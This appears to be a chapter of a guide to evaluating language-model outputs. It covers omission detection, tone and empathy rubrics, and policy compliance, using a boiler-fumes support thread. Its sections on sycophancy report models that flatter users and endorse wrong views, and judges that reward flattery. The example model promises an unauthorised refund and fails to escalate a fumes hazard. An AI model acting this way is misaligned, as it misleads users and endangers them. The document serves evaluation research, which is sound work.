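A model judge may miss important omissions if it is given only the thread and the summary, without the list, and asked whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 293 pairs of notes by deleting one fact from a complete note, and 202 pairs by adding or altering something. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

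In real use, a judge has no complete copy of the note to compare with. When judging single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Detection improved when the method first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing both steps in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

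Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Some of its advantage may come from reasoning before answering, which the eight original judges were not allowed to do. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs a judge of this kind. But the gap between additions and omissions also appeared with a judge from a second model family.

### Lists made from people's summaries

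Researchers in summarisation have made such lists for two decades. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau assumed that no single best summary exists and proposed the Pyramid method. Several people summarise the same text. An annotator then identifies the pieces of information in their summaries, however they are worded, and weights each piece by the number of summaries that contain it. In an example from *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), all six writers reported that an executive named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so this fact has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. The name comes from the usual shape of the results, with a few facts at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

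The score compares a summary with the best one possible:

$$P = \frac{\text{total weight of the facts in the summary}}{\text{highest total weight possible with } X \text{ facts}}$$

In the version that worked better in practice, X is the average number of facts in the human summaries. Suppose four employees summarise the boiler thread. All four mention the smell and the headaches, three mention the unanswered calls, two the service, two the refund request and one the hours when the customer can take calls. That makes 16 mentions, or four facts per summary, so X is 4. Each fact is worth one point for each employee who mentioned it. The model's summary contains the smell, the calls, the service and the refund request, worth 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. The four most-mentioned facts are worth 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the score is 11/13, or 0.85. This is far too high for a summary that omits the headaches,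 because the score measures how widely people agree that a fact belongs in the summary and ignores the risk that leaving it out might kill someone.

The method also needs several writers. With only one, the same summary could score from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the writer. Nenkova and colleagues compared pairs of summaries using nine writers, then repeated the comparisons with fewer. The result differed from the nine-writer result 35% of the time with one writer, 14% with four and 10% with five. They recommend using four or five.

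*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) simplified the procedure by splitting one reference summary into "atomic content units", facts so small that splitting them further would not make grading clearer. Crowd workers then decided whether each fact appeared in a model's summary, and the score was the share of facts that did. The workers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of grades. *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that the definition of a unit is still ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition may be impossible. This ambiguity does little harm when graders use the same list for every summary of a text. Losing the weights is a bigger problem, because a single reference can't show which facts are important.

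### Lists made for a stated reader

Both methods assume that human-written summaries contain what they should. Fox and colleagues checked this for 98 notes that clinicians had written as reference answers for two public datasets. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem in the first dataset. A list copied from an existing summary repeats its omissions, so it is safer to make the list from the source.

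The boiler company's list of eight key facts is drawn from the thread and written for a dispatcher. To make it, someone reads the thread sentence by sentence and asks what the dispatcher might do differently without each fact. Without knowing about the headaches, the dispatcher might send an engineer tomorrow instead of telling the family to leave now. Without the boiler model, the engineer might bring the wrong part. Leaving out the customer's nine years with the company would change nothing, so a stricter list would omit that fact. A colleague who only processes refunds would need a different list, with the £120 at the top.

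Nobody has time to do this for live threads. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning what matters from old summaries. The study used 5,000 hospital admissions that doctors had summarized before language models were in wide use. GPT-5-mini marked which sentences in each patient's records the doctor's summary reflected, and a smaller model learned to predict those marks. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences in the record, and a judge flags any of the top 100 that the new summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

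A company with years of summaries written by staff could copy this approach, but it would learn what staff usually included, which may differ from what they should have included. If dispatchers' notes rarely mentioned symptoms, the headaches would rank low. The company could fix this by writing a rule that every hazard and symptom is a key fact.

### Scoring completeness

With a list in hand, completeness is a simple proportion. The model's summary contains four of the eight key facts:

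$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts in the output}}{\text{all key facts}} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.50$$

If critical facts have a weight of 3, important facts 2 and minor facts 1, the whole list is worth 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15. The summary earns 3 for the smell and 2 each for the service, the calls and the refund request:

$$\text{weighted completeness} = \frac{\text{weight of key facts in the output}}{\text{weight of all key facts}} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.60$$

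Weighting raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60 for a summary that omits a child's headaches, because the three minor facts it also omits now count for less. A summary with the smell, the headaches, the unanswered calls and the customer's phone hours would get the same two scores and be much safer. A summary that omitted only the headaches would get a weighted score of 12/15, or 0.80, and so would one that omitted only the three minor facts.

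Larger weights help but don't solve the problem. If critical facts had a weight of 10, omitting only the headaches would still give 19/29, or 0.66, which would pass if the pass mark were low enough. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that models covered low-stakes items well but often left out actions such as emergency escalation. It concludes that a critical omission should cap the score, whatever else the output contains. At the very least, the company should report the number of missing critical facts next to the proportion.

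Raters also need a rule for facts that a summary only partly includes. "The customer smells fumes" omits "since Tuesday", and a strict rater would count the whole fact as missing. As with any bundled criterion, the company should split a fact whose parts matter separately. A fact that the summary gets wrong should earn nothing for completeness. "Her daughter's headaches have stopped" mentions the headaches, but the dispatcher still doesn't learn that she has them. The false claim that the refund is approved doesn't change the fact that the customer requested one, so the request still counts towards completeness, and the claim of approval counts against grounding.

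### Weighting a fact by its effect on a diagnosis

Weights of 3, 2 and 1 reflect someone's opinion of what matters. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) instead bases weights on how much each fact matters to a decision, namely which illnesses a doctor would consider. It grades summaries of doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation, checks which ones the summary omits, and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rates each fact's importance to those diagnoses. The summary loses 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

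A fact can also matter because nothing else points the same way. GPT-4 therefore groups the facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of size $|S|$ gets a uniqueness score of $1/|S|$. Pain and swelling in the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each scores 1/2, and a doctor who reads about one can still suspect it. A fact that is alone in its group scores 1. The penalty for each omitted fact $f$ is its importance $i_f$ or its highest uniqueness score $u_f$, whichever is greater, and the summary's total is

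$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omitted}} \max(i_f, u_f)$$

In one example, a patient is tired and dizzy, and the summary omits five facts. The penalty is 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, which could explain both symptoms, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 for each of three other facts, including a trip to Vermont and two cheeseburgers. The total is 1.8. Omitting the trip would carry a larger penalty if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, because a fact's importance depends on the patient.

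Three doctors checked 330 of these judgements. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance ratings and only had to correct them. The sum also has the same flaw as any weighted total, in that many minor omissions can outweigh a serious one. Omitting eleven unimportant facts is penalized by 1.1 points, more than omitting one critical fact.

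The boiler company could borrow the idea and weight each fact by how much it affects the dispatcher's decision, but it would have to choose the decision carefully. If the weights depended only on whether the case is labelled "routine" or "escalate", the headaches would get no weight, because company policy requires escalation for fumes alone. Yet the headaches greatly affect how fast someone calls and what that person tells the family.

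### Omissions in clinical notes

Medicine has the best measurements of how often models leave things out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts for GPT-4, to produce 450 notes from 25 general-practice consultations. Fifty doctors graded the notes on a platform called CREOLA, with two reviewing each note and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript to find hallucinations, and each sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

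| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 49,590 in transcripts | 12,999 in notes |
| Sentences with an error | 1,712 (3.45%) | 191 (1.47%) |
| Errors per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Major errors | 286 (16.7% of omissions) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The notes had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The headline rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations understate this gap because omissions are measured against the transcript, which is much longer than the note. Asgari and colleagues rightly stress that any one hallucination was more likely to be major than any one omission. But if the errors are spread evenly across notes, a note is still more than three times as likely to leave out something major as to include something major that is invented.

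They grade the risk of major errors with a method from medical device safety, which combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could cause. Frequency runs from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and harm runs from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. For the boiler company, this method would rate omitting a headache as far riskier than omitting a phone number, even if both omissions were equally common.

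Across four set-ups that produced structured notes, better prompts cut major omissions in the 25 notes from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54. The later prompts told the model to record every important negative finding and keep any quantities. The researchers wrote and tested the prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the prompts might do less well on new ones. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which was using some of these prompts in its product. Surprisingly, having GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note led to more major omissions, 47 compared with 24 for an ordinary structured prompt, so listing facts may help more with judging notes than with writing them.

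Studies of later models also find that omissions are the main problem. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians graded 30 summaries item by item. They marked 15.6% of items as missing information and 3.1% as hallucinated. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In their own test of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians each reviewed the ten most likely omissions per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. These counts could be too low, because the clinicians didn't search the rest of the records, or too high, because the researchers included no false candidates to test whether the clinicians would reject them. Newer models may omit less, but a company that checks only for hallucinations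 would miss the more common type of error.

### Omissions that favour one side

A summary can also be incomplete in a consistent direction. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarise 200 Swiss court decisions, sometimes with no role and sometimes as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one party. Other models listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as good, bad or neutral for one side, and checked which ones each summary included. The researchers then calculated

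$$\text{favourability} = \text{share of favourable facts included} - \text{share of unfavourable facts included}$$

A summary with 8 of 10 favourable facts and 5 of 10 unfavourable ones scores 0.3.

Summaries written for a party's lawyer generally included fewer facts than neutral ones, even though some were much longer. In criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words when written for a defence lawyer and 337 when the prompt gave no role. The defence prompt asked for supporting arguments and rebuttals, which lengthen a summary without adding facts about the case.

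The evidence that models picked facts to suit their side is weaker. Defence summaries scored 0.012 or 0.041 on favourability, depending on the labelling model, while summaries with no role scored slightly higher, at 0.047 and 0.048. But three people with legal training who reviewed ten of the cases saw a clear tilt. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The tilt may come more from the arguments and framing than from the choice of facts, in which case counting facts would miss most of it.

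The boiler company has an interest of its own, so it should run a similar check. Four of the eight key facts reflect badly on it: the fumes, the headaches, the recent service and the unanswered calls. The model's summary includes three of these and one of the other four, so it doesn't appear to favor the company. One thread is weak evidence, but if summaries of a few hundred threads omitted embarrassing facts more often than equally important ones, someone should look at the prompt.

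### Relevance and length

The easiest way to get full completeness is to include everything. Relevance measures the cost of doing that:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{statements that give a key fact}}{\text{all statements in the output}}$$

Suppose a summary includes all eight key facts and ten trivial ones, such as "the thread has two entries" and "the customer wrote the first entry." Its completeness is 8/8, but the trivial facts lower its relevance to 8/18, or 0.44, even though such padding would raise a grounding score.

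| Summary | Completeness | Weighted completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two critical facts | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The critical and important facts | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All eight key facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All eight and ten trivial ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The second summary may well be the best for a busy dispatcher, even though the third has higher scores. The scores in the table also don't reflect order, so the last summary would score the same whether it mentioned the fumes first or eighteenth. The company should calculate relevance from grounded claims only and leave invented claims to the grounding criterion. Otherwise, an invented claim like the loose seal could raise the relevance score, because it would interest a dispatcher very much if it were real.

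People who judge by overall impression don't reliably penalise padding. When Liu and colleagues' raters judged summaries without a list of facts, their grades followed their general taste in summaries, and they tended to prefer longer ones. Asking staff which of two summaries they prefer could therefore reward the model for writing more.

A length limit is a cruder check than relevance, but a program can apply it. One way to set the limit is to write the shortest natural summary that contains every critical and important fact:

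> The customer has smelled fumes since Tuesday, and her daughter keeps getting headaches. We serviced the boiler on 3 March. She has called twice without an answer and wants a £120 refund.

This has 32 words, so a limit of 40 would leave enough room for this thread. The company would do the same for a sample of threads, including the most complicated ones. If those need 90 words, a single limit of 40 would force the model to omit hazards from the threads that have the most. A limit that increases with the number of critical and important facts would avoid this on the test set. For live threads, the company could set a generous fixed limit and require hazards to come first.

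Liu and colleagues use a gradual penalty instead. A summary of length $|s|$ that is longer than the reference summary, of length $|r|$, has its completeness multiplied by

$$e^{(1 - |s|/|r|)/\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ makes the penalty harsher. With $\alpha$ set to 2 and the 32-word summary as the reference, a 48-word summary keeps 78% of its score. The formula takes no account of what the extra 16 words contain, so a second hazard costs as much as a paragraph of pleasantries.

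A tight limit also changes how completeness should be scored. If there is room for only four facts, no summary can get 15 points, so the Pyramid method would divide the model's 9 points by the value of the best possible four facts, 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. The summary without the headaches would then score 0.90. Leaving out the phone hours is reasonable under this limit, but the model should still have included the sick child rather than the refund.

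### When experts disagree about what is essential

The 31 clinicians in Deschepper's study often disagreed about what was missing from the model's outputs. Their agreement on omissions was 0.198 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa but used for larger groups. Their agreement on hallucinations was only slightly higher, at 0.235, so omissions aren't uniquely hard to judge. One cause was the unclear instruction to "show temporary medication". The clinicians interpreted it differently, so some marked information as missing that others didn't think the model had been asked for.

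Disagreements like this one call for a clearer definition. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models that graded the importance of facts without guidance had a kappa of only 0.177. With written definitions of each level, two graders reached 0.662. The second test also used a different pair of models and more facts, so the definitions don't deserve all the credit. But a clinician from outside the study who used the same definitions gave the expected grade to 9 of 12 findings and was one level off on the other three. The boiler company's definitions could be:

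- Critical: without this fact, the dispatcher might leave someone in danger.
- Important: without it, the dispatcher would have to open the thread or call the customer before acting.
- Minor: it saves somebody a little time.

Some disagreement will remain because experts know different things. Suppose five phone staff grade the headaches as minor and the gas engineer grades them as critical. The average weight would be 8/6, or 1.33, so the one opinion based on knowledge of carbon monoxide would have little effect. Averaging is fine for facts such as the customer's phone hours, but for hazards the company should keep the highest grade that anyone can justify. Fox and colleagues took the lower grade when their graders disagreed. That is sensible for a benchmark designed to avoid exaggerating the severity of omissions, but it's the wrong choice for a company trying not to miss a serious omission.

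For the rest, the company can report two scores instead of forcing a consensus. Suppose three experts all list the five critical and important facts, but only one also lists the three minor ones. The model's summary contains 4 of the 5 facts that everyone lists (0.80) and 4 of the 8 that anyone lists (0.50). Three of the four missing facts are minor ones that the experts disagree about including, but all three experts list the fourth, the headaches.

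## Tone

The model's reply to the boiler customer opens with "Hi there!" and ends with "Have a wonderful day!" Both phrases would suit someone who has just booked an annual service by chat, but they are badly wrong for a mother who has smelled fumes since Tuesday and whose daughter keeps getting headaches. A rater can't judge the tone of a reply without knowing who will read it, through which channel and in what situation.

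Tone is harder to specify than grounding or completeness. A rater can check a claim against the thread, but can't use the thread to settle whether a reply is "professional" or "empathetic". One rater may take "professional" to mean formal and brief, and another may take it to mean calm and kind. They could both follow the criterion and give the same reply opposite grades.

### What practitioners meant by "inclusive"

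Practitioners in the EvalAssist study interpreted inclusiveness very differently. Ashktorab and colleagues had several models write an email about an office Christmas party, then asked practitioners for a criterion to judge how inclusive each version was. Some wanted the email to name many holidays, such as Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted no mention of any particular culture. One participant considered cost and checked that the gift exchange stayed within $40.

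One of the emails suggests decorating with menorahs, kinaras and Diwali lamps, and asks people to keep gifts under $20. The people who wanted many holidays included would pass it, as would the one who cared about cost, but anyone who wanted no culture mentioned would fail it.

Participants rewrote their criteria in several ways:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add words to look for | Mentions different cultures and holidays | Also uses words like "festive" instead of terms exclusive to one culture |
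| Cover fewer groups | Inclusive to all cultures, backgrounds, genders and so on | Inclusive to all cultures and backgrounds |
| Define the failing grade more fully | Focuses on only one culture | Focuses on only one holiday, group or culture |

Another participant added a pair of examples, in which "Happy Holidays!" passes and "Merry Christmas!" fails.

The examples and the added vocabulary probably help most, because a rater can find those words in the email. Removing "genders" shortens the criterion but leaves "inclusive" as vague as before. Even a precise criterion can be wrong for the email's readers. Raters could all agree on whether an email names four holidays while half the staff would prefer it named none. Ashktorab and colleagues therefore recommend that the people affected, including end users, decide what a word like "inclusive" means before anyone gives it to a model judge.

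### From a tone word to observable features

Suppose the boiler company starts with the criterion "The reply is professional and empathetic." The company first specifies that the reader is a customer who has reported a hazard, is reading a text message and may still be in the house. It then lists features that a rater can point to in the reply and defines what counts as a pass for each.

| Feature | Pass boundary | The model's reply |
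|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the problem | Names the hazard and any symptoms the customer reported | Fail: mentions neither |
| Doesn't blame the customer | Never suggests that she caused the problem or should have acted sooner | Pass |
| Isn't cheerful about a danger | Contains no jokes, "great news", or cheerful greeting or sign-off | Fail: "Great news" and "Have a wonderful day!" |
| Is easy to read | No sentence over 20 words, and no unexplained technical terms | Pass: no sentence has more than seven words |

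A program can check sentence length, but it would measure cheerfulness poorly. Counting exclamation marks would catch this reply, but it would also fail "Leave the house now!" and pass "Lovely to hear from you." The company also needs a separate version of the criteria for routine threads, where a cheerful greeting is fine.

Some features come in degrees. The company could score acknowledgement 0 if the reply ignores the problem, 1 if it refers vaguely to "your issue", and 2 if it names the fumes and the headaches. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that helps people write and revise rubrics, warns that poorly defined criteria and levels lower agreement between raters. A scale from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic" would have that problem.

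Finally, the company adds pairs of examples that differ mainly in tone.

| Passes | Fails |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry nobody answered your calls. Fumes and headaches can be dangerous, so please leave the house now." | "Lovely to hear from you. Fumes and headaches can be dangerous, so please leave the house now." |
| "Please keep the boiler off until an engineer has checked it." | "You should have turned the boiler off on Tuesday." |

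Both replies in the first pair give the same safety advice, so only the opening decides the grade.

### How far people and model judges agree

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how consistently people and models grade empathy. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions from four sets of criteria, three already published and one new. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd.

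Agreement varied widely from question to question:

| What the rater looks for | Between experts | Experts and model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| An attempt to explore the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrasing that demonstrates understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 |
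| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Experts agreed most about advice and questions, which are visible in the text, and less about understanding, which they had to infer. This supports listing observable features instead of asking whether a reply is "empathetic". The last row shows that this judge was poor at recognising dismissal, which matters for the boiler company because a reply that ignores a sick child is dismissive. A newer model may do better, but the company should test its recognition of dismissal separately instead of relying on a good average.

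Model judges also have trouble rating deference, a trait close to flattery. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated the style of 300 responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that a model judge's scores for outreach messages correlated at only 0.171 with the average score from three human raters. It argues that on such subjective rubrics, a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

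A study of emotional support shows, however, that this limit isn't strict. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) splits "supportive" into three kinds of behaviour. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. Each kind covers three narrower behaviours. Raters marked each narrower behaviour as present or absent, then rated the strength of those present from 1 to 4.

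Two raters with clinical training agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. For endorsing, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.65 against the average of their scores. Averaging cancels some of each rater's individual errors, so a judge can match the average better than the raters match each other without being better than the raters. With only two raters and 60 responses, a different pair of experts might have produced a noticeably different average.

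### Flattery and false reassurance

A reply can seem supportive because it agrees with the reader, even when the reader is wrong. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". If the boiler company asks customers how supportive its replies feel, it may reward sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants either imagined being in the wrong in a conflict or discussed a real one. They rated replies that took their side about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that didn't. The flattering replies also made them more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

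In one of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or whether they would try to repair the relationship. The harm came from what the reply endorsed, so a criterion that only controls warmth would miss it.

Model judges can be even more susceptible to flattery than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain and a flattering version of each answer to questions in which a user expressed an opinion. Three model judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. People may have resisted flattery better here than in the conflict experiments because it was aimed at someone else.

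Raters can also fail to notice endorsement when a rubric asks them to look for it. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend role led to more endorsement of the user's account and less reframing, while the therapist role did the opposite. In a sample of these replies, lay raters found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They also gave the three styles nearly the same average helpfulness, between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4, so a helpfulness score would not have revealed how the styles differed.

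Using tone scores to train a model could make the problem worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose rubrics either stressed or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Stressing these values raised the rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users by 2.95 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the danger comes from particular wordings, not rubrics in general.

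Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained five models directly on warm replies. They created these by rewriting model replies from existing conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. After training, the models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Training on cold, direct replies caused no comparable increase.

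Their definition of warmth shows why the choice of features matters. It included expressions of empathy and informal language, but also "validating language", which can easily become agreement. The boiler company should leave validation out of its tone features and write two separate criteria:

- The reply does not suggest that anyone is safe unless someone qualified has checked.
- The reply accepts the customer's explanation of a fault only if the staff notes confirm it.

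"I can see why you're worried about your daughter" passes the first criterion, and "I'm sure your daughter will be fine" fails it. If the customer had blamed the service for the smell, "An engineer needs to check whether the service caused it" would pass the second criterion, and "You're right, our technician caused this" would fail. Giving tone a low weight in the final verdict would limit the reward for flattery, but detecting flattery requires separate criteria.

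### Noise or a difference between audiences

One view is that raters disagree about tone because some of them make mistakes and need better instructions. The study by Kumar and colleagues provides evidence for this. One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Four crowd workers interpreted it in four ways: as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, demonstrating understanding, and dismissing emotions. These readings seem unlikely to be equally good. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trained raters using another set of empathy criteria reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

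But even after an hour of training, the crowd workers who labelled one of the four datasets were less consistent than the experts.

The other view is that raters disagree because different people want different things. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated how empathetic the replies felt. On six of the nine questions, the crowd agreed with these support-seekers more closely (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). The experts may have applied their theory consistently but missed how the replies felt to the people receiving them. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the crowd and the support-seekers both gave generous scores out of politeness.

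Preferences also vary between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies when a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim. The difference was +23.4 percentage points among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 in a dataset with raters from five countries. The two groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap isn't purely cultural. But a company would get a different idea of what people like depending on which of the two datasets it trained on.

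Both views can be right about the same set of grades. The company can partly separate them by having raters grade the same replies again a week later. If raters often reverse their own grades, the criterion is unclear or the raters are careless. If they repeat their grades and mostly agree within their group, but the groups differ, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste.

Suppose ten customers over 70 and ten under 30 grade two replies about a delayed appointment as respectful or not.

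| Reply | Over 70 | Under 30 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| Informal | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The overall scores are identical, but one group likes the formal reply and the other dislikes it. If age made no difference, a gap as large as 9 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. The company should report the two groups separately, and could then use the formal reply for older customers or the informal one for everyone.

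Customers should decide how formal a reply is. But if a mother asks whether a faulty boiler has put her daughter in danger, a gas engineer should decide whether the reply may say that her daughter will be fine, because the engineer is better able to judge the danger.

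## Policy compliance

Policy compliance is whether an output follows the written rules of the organisation that uses the model. A rater needs those rules as well as the thread. In the boiler example, the reply's promise of £120 is a fault only because the company has a rule against it, which does not appear in the thread, and another company might let staff promise refunds freely.

Under the boiler company's one-sentence policy, staff must escalate reports of fumes at once and may not promise refunds. Raters could still disagree about whether a customer who smelled fumes last month has "reported fumes", or whether "we'll see you right" is a promise.

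### From a policy to checks

The company first splits the sentence into two rules, because an output can follow one and break the other. It then records five things about each rule.

| | Fumes rule | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applies when | Anyone in the thread reports fumes | The customer asks for money back |
| Requires or forbids | Requires the decision "escalate", at once | Forbids any statement that the company will pay |
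| Exceptions | None | A staff note records that a manager has approved the payment |
| In a conflict | Comes before every other rule | Gives way to any safety rule |
| Evidence of a breach | The decision, and the time when the case reached the senior team | The words of the reply, read with the staff notes |

Most of this table isn't in the written policy. The refund rule, read literally, would stop staff from telling a customer about a refund that a manager had already approved. The company probably doesn't want that, but whoever is responsible for the policy should decide, not a rater while grading.

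The output breaks both rules in the boiler thread. Its decision is "routine" although the customer reports fumes, and when she asks for her money back, the model replies "we will refund your £120". The exception doesn't apply, because the staff note records only that the request has gone to a manager. Even if the manager approved the request the next day, the reply would still have broken the rule when the model wrote it.

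Examples help to settle what counts as a promise.

| Passes | Fails |
|---|---|
| "A manager is looking at your refund request." | "You'll have your £120 back by Friday." |
| "I can't promise a refund." | "I'm sure the manager will approve it." |

A program that failed every reply containing the word "refund" would get all four wrong.

A program can enforce some policy rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns the policies of three simulated businesses into 45 formal rules for agents, which are models that use tools to read and change records. An automated step drafted the rules, and people corrected them. The rules cover only what software can enforce when an agent uses a tool, so they don't cover promises made in messages. Two of the rules are stricter than the original policy, so the researchers separately count the actions those rules block. Otherwise, an agent could appear to break a policy it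 had followed.

### Pass, fail or not applicable

As with other criteria, raters should mark a rule "not applicable" when nothing in the thread falls under it, and leave that thread out of the rule's count. This matters most for rules that rarely apply, such as the one about fumes.

Suppose the model handles 1,000 threads, 20 of them mention fumes, and it fails to escalate 10 of those. If the other 980 count as passes, the company can report that the model kept the rule 99% of the time. The useful figure is

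$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the rule applies and the output keeps it}}{\text{cases where the rule applies}} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.50$$

With only 20 relevant cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Another thousand ordinary threads would barely narrow that range, so the company should add threads about fumes to its test set.

The same problem appears in real data. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests automatic checks on logs of customer-service agents. For one rule about spending, 221 logs had the label "no violation", but only 22 included a completed charge or refund. A checker that detected only whether money had moved could label the other 199 "no violation" without applying the rule.

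Marking a case "not applicable" can also hide a breach. Suppose a rater doesn't recognise "it smells like a car exhaust in here" as a report of fumes, and mistakes like this remove four of the ten breaches from the count. Compliance rises from 10/20 (50%) to 10/16 (63%), although the model's outputs haven't changed. Someone should therefore read the thread and decide which rules apply before seeing the output.

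Whether a rule applies should not depend on what the model writes, either. If the refund rule applied whenever a reply mentioned refunds, a model could raise its compliance rate by adding "I can't promise a refund" to every message. In the table, whether the rule applies depends on what the customer asked for, which avoids this problem. The company can separately count refund promises that customers didn't ask for.

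### τ-bench and its successors

The best-known tests of agents that must follow a company's policy come from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a model plays a customer, and the agent gets a policy document and tools that change a simulated database. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids.

According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the original τ-bench came out in June 2024 with airline and retail tasks. τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and added telecom tasks in which the customer must carry out some steps. τ³-bench came out in March 2026 with voice calls, corrections to older tasks, and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. In one banking task, a customer disputes a transaction and requests a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so an agent that handles the requests in the wrong order leaves incorrect records.

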